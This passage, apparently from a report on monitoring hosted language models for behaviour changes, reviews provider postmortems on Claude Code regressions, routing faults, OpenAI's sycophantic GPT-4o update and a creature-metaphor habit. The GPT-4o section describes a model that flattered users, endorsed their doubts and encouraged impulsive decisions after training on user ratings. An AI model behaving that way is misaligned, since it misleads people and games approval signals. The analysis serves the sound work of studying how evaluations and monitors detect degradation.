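Like any rule with a moving reference, the survey's rule can miss slow drift. Suppose the average log-probabilities drift by 0.1 a day. Consecutive 24-hour windows then differ by about 0.1, well below the threshold of 1.0. After a month the total movement is 3.0, enough to change a token's probability twentyfold, but the rule still raises no alarm. The survey's count of 37 therefore covers only fairly sudden changes. The same test statistic would work with a fixed reference, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM in future work.

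A hosted model's weights don't change with use, so slow change would usually have to come from many small updates or from a gradual rollout, in which a growing share of requests goes to a new version. Rollouts are hard to detect early with model equality testing. When 10% of requests go to the new version, the overall distribution of answers has shifted by a tenth of the full difference between versions, and the squared discrepancy is a hundredth of its final value. Detecting this shift would take roughly 100 times as many answers as detecting the completed change.

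Of these studies, Kaplan's experiment comes closest to testing gradual change, because the share of harmful advice rose in steps. But each step was a separately trained model, and he measured how large a shift the test could detect. None of the experiments, including this one, measured how long a monitor would take to notice a hosted model getting a little worse each day.

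## Providers' own accounts of unnoticed behaviour changes

Providers have deployment records that outside testers lack, so they can often date a change and explain its cause. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published several accounts of changes that made their products worse but passed their own checks unnoticed. In almost every case, the first sign was complaints from users or staff.

### Three changes to Claude Code

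In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three separate changes.

Claude models can reason for a longer or shorter time before answering. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because long delays had made the program seem frozen for some users. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the new default in the program. Users soon complained, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

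Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. The next change, which Anthropic released on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a fault, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, and the model continued working without the reasons for its earlier actions. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

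Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and employees' use of the product all missed the fault. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing stored work from earlier turns, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Monitoring how much computation resumed sessions used might therefore have revealed the fault before anyone judged the quality of the answers.

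On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic then used a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

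A drop of that size is hard to detect. If an evaluation has 500 tasks and the model normally solves 70% of them, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Searching many evaluations for a drop also makes it more likely that one will turn up by chance. But the same evaluation showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

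### How three steps can look like a slow decline

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 5% of coding sessions normally fail. Lower effort raises the failure rate by two percentage points in half of all sessions. The caching fault raises it by ten points in the 20% of sessions that users resume after a long break. The brevity instruction raises it by two points in all sessions.

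| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | None | 5% |
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | 6% |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort, caching fault | 8% |
| 7–9 April | Caching fault | 7% |
| 10–15 April | None | 5% |
| 16–19 April | Brevity instruction | 7% |

Between 3 and 26 March the rate rises by three points, or about 0.13 points a day, which is close to the claims agent's gradual drift. Real data would blur the steps further, because the caching fault affected only sessions that had sat idle, and users may have installed the version with the fix on different days. Those staggered installations could also hide the recovery in mid-April, the only part of the table that clearly doesn't fit a steady decline.

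Few users would experience anything like the average. Someone who always chose high effort and never took long breaks would notice nothing until 16 April. Someone who left sessions open overnight would see a sudden change on 26 March, so the two users' complaints would seem to contradict each other.

Monitoring resumed sessions separately would reveal the caching fault sooner. If the fault were the only change, each resumed session would provide about 0.070 units of evidence, compared with 0.0038 for an average session in the pooled data. Only a fifth of sessions are resumed, but a monitor limited to them would still raise an alarm in little more than a quarter of the time that pooled monitoring would take. However, someone has to think of separating them before the fault occurs.

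Some users had logs detailed enough to study the decline themselves. According to the technical blog ice-ice-bear (2026), Stella Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,000 tool calls was one of the outside audits that put pressure on Anthropic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

Users who watch an agent work can notice such problems and correct them. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, quotes a user who warned that in automated pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed until several tasks later. An insurer's claims agent is similar to these pipelines because nobody reads most of its decisions as it makes them.

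### A fault that reached a growing share of requests

When users complained about Claude 3 in April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that he could see nowhere for drift to occur, because every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software (Willison, 2024). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) later showed that a model's answers can get worse even when its weights stay the same.

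Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025. The longest-lasting one sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. According to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it affected a small percentage of requests from 5 August and a growing share from 29 August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. As a result, some users got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

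From 25 August, another fault made some servers produce odd characters or broken code. It lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. The third fault was a compiler error on Google's TPU chips, in the step that selects the most probable next tokens. It affected the small Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

Early complaints again looked like normal variation, and Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. The early evidence of the routing fault was weak, as it is in a gradual rollout. Suppose 5% of requests normally fail, but 25% of misrouted requests do. Each request then provides about 220 times as much evidence of the fault when 16% of requests are misrouted as when 1% are.

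Anthropic handles so many requests that even weak evidence would add up quickly if it had a reliable measure of failure, but its evaluations did not provide one. In passages that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that the evaluations did not detect the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made it harder to find examples of the fault.

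Repair and diagnosis overlapped. FAUN.dev, a site for software developers, dates the main routing fix to 4 September, but it was not complete on Google's cloud service until 16 September or on Amazon's until 18 September. In its log on 9 September, Anthropic described two resolved faults and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. Three days later, it added that one of the faults had also affected Opus 3.

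### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In the Claude cases, most of the provider's tests did not detect the changes. In April 2025, OpenAI had misleading test results for an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before release, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their responses with those of other users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and chose to launch because of the positive user data.

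Those data were a poor check on this update because OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also counted such ratings. A model trained to get good ratings can score well on them whether or not its answers have improved. An insurer that judged its claims agent by claimants' satisfaction would have a similar problem, since an agent that wrongly approved more claims would probably get better ratings.

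OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The change was large and visible in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many of them.

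### A habit that grew from one model to the next

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors, a mostly harmless change that is the closest of these cases to gradual drift. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that no falling evaluation score or unusual training measurement drew attention to the change.

In November 2025, complaints that the model was too familiar led OpenAI to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked OpenAI to include "goblin" in the search. Use of the word had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, but the increase did not seem alarming. After GPT-5.4 used it even more often, a second investigation found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many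 mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The reward for the Nerdy personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, probably because OpenAI reused some of the model's own text to train it further. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even without the Nerdy prompt.

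Once someone had suggested the word "goblin", OpenAI could measure the change easily and without labels, but it had no reason to count that word before then. The growth also appeared only across several releases, because each release was a separate step. A provider that compares each model only with its predecessor may accept every small increase, which is the usual problem with a moving reference.

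### Complaints without a single cause

In autumn 2025, users reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse after a new model arrived on 15 September. OpenAI saw no immediate evidence of a decline in its main product measures or in its employees' own use. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a dedicated team investigated full-time for a week and found no "conclusive large issue" to explain the complaints.

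The team did find several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions, so it could have raised the overall failure rate by less than 0.25 percentage points. People were also using Codex differently. More sessions involved compaction, which lowered performance when repeated, and users were connecting more external tools. Part of the decline may therefore have come from an input shift, which tests with fixed tasks would not show.

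OpenAI's investigation missed a regression that the user johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces to a security measure in a version of Codex released on 1 October. The regression was still present when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. The user reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and a fix followed the next day.

Providers have continued to acknowledge problems, though in less detail. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex acknowledged on 15 May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users, and said the next day that the problem was fixed. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened a public incident notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), about a "potential issue" with three of its developer services. Opening an investigation doesn't establish that the model had got worse.

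### Silent, misleading and ignored signals

The table compares the better-documented cases. The times run from the start of each change to its repair, using the providers' own dates.

| Change | Time to repair | What the provider's own signals showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower effort | 34 days | A slight drop, which Anthropic accepted |
| Claude Code: caching fault | 15 days | Nothing |
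| Claude Code: brevity instruction | 4 days | Nothing until Anthropic ran broader tests |
| Claude: routing fault | 30 days, longer on partners' clouds | Nothing clear |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 4 to 5 days | Good user ratings; some testers had doubts |
| GPT-5.1 onwards: creature words | About 4 months to remove the cause | Nothing, since no evaluation covered them |

The two faults repaired most quickly were unusually easy to detect. Almost anyone could notice GPT-4o's flattery, and Anthropic was already investigating Claude Code when it added the brevity instruction. Faults that affected only some sessions or servers lasted for weeks.

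The most common problem was that providers' checks did not detect the change, and the obvious remedy is broader checks. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more staff use the same version as the public. For GPT-4o, broader tests would not have been enough if OpenAI had still let good ratings outweigh its testers' doubts. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over such doubts even when A/B results look good.

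### How much the published cases leave out

Published incidents are a biased sample because providers have little reason to report a fault publicly if their monitors catch it before users notice. So the prominence of complaints in these cases doesn't prove that internal monitors usually fail. The sample also excludes changes that nobody noticed. The endpoint surveys suggest that there are many of these, but don't show how many did harm. A provider could estimate what share of faults it misses by planting faults of known size in its internal version and counting how many its monitors and staff find.

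The reports also do not show how often complaints are wrong. In a post about a case where Claude Opus 4.1 really had been degraded for 56.5 hours, Willison (2025) remarks that complaints about declining models are often unfounded. Complaints can increase because a product has more users, or because news of an update leads people to look for faults.

Suppose complaints surge in 80% of months with a real fault and in 10% of months without one. If one month in 10 has a fault, 47% of surges occur in a month with a fault. If only one month in 50 has a fault, 14% do. Nobody outside the companies knows which fault rate is closer to the truth, and the companies may not know either.

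Nearly all the documented changes happened in a single step or a staged rollout. Even the routing fault grew after a particular date, and the creature words increased with new models. Engineers could eventually trace each problem to a release, a setting or a reward. With a continuous decline, they would have no such event to look for, and users would have no particular day when the product seemed to break. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that continuous declines are rare.
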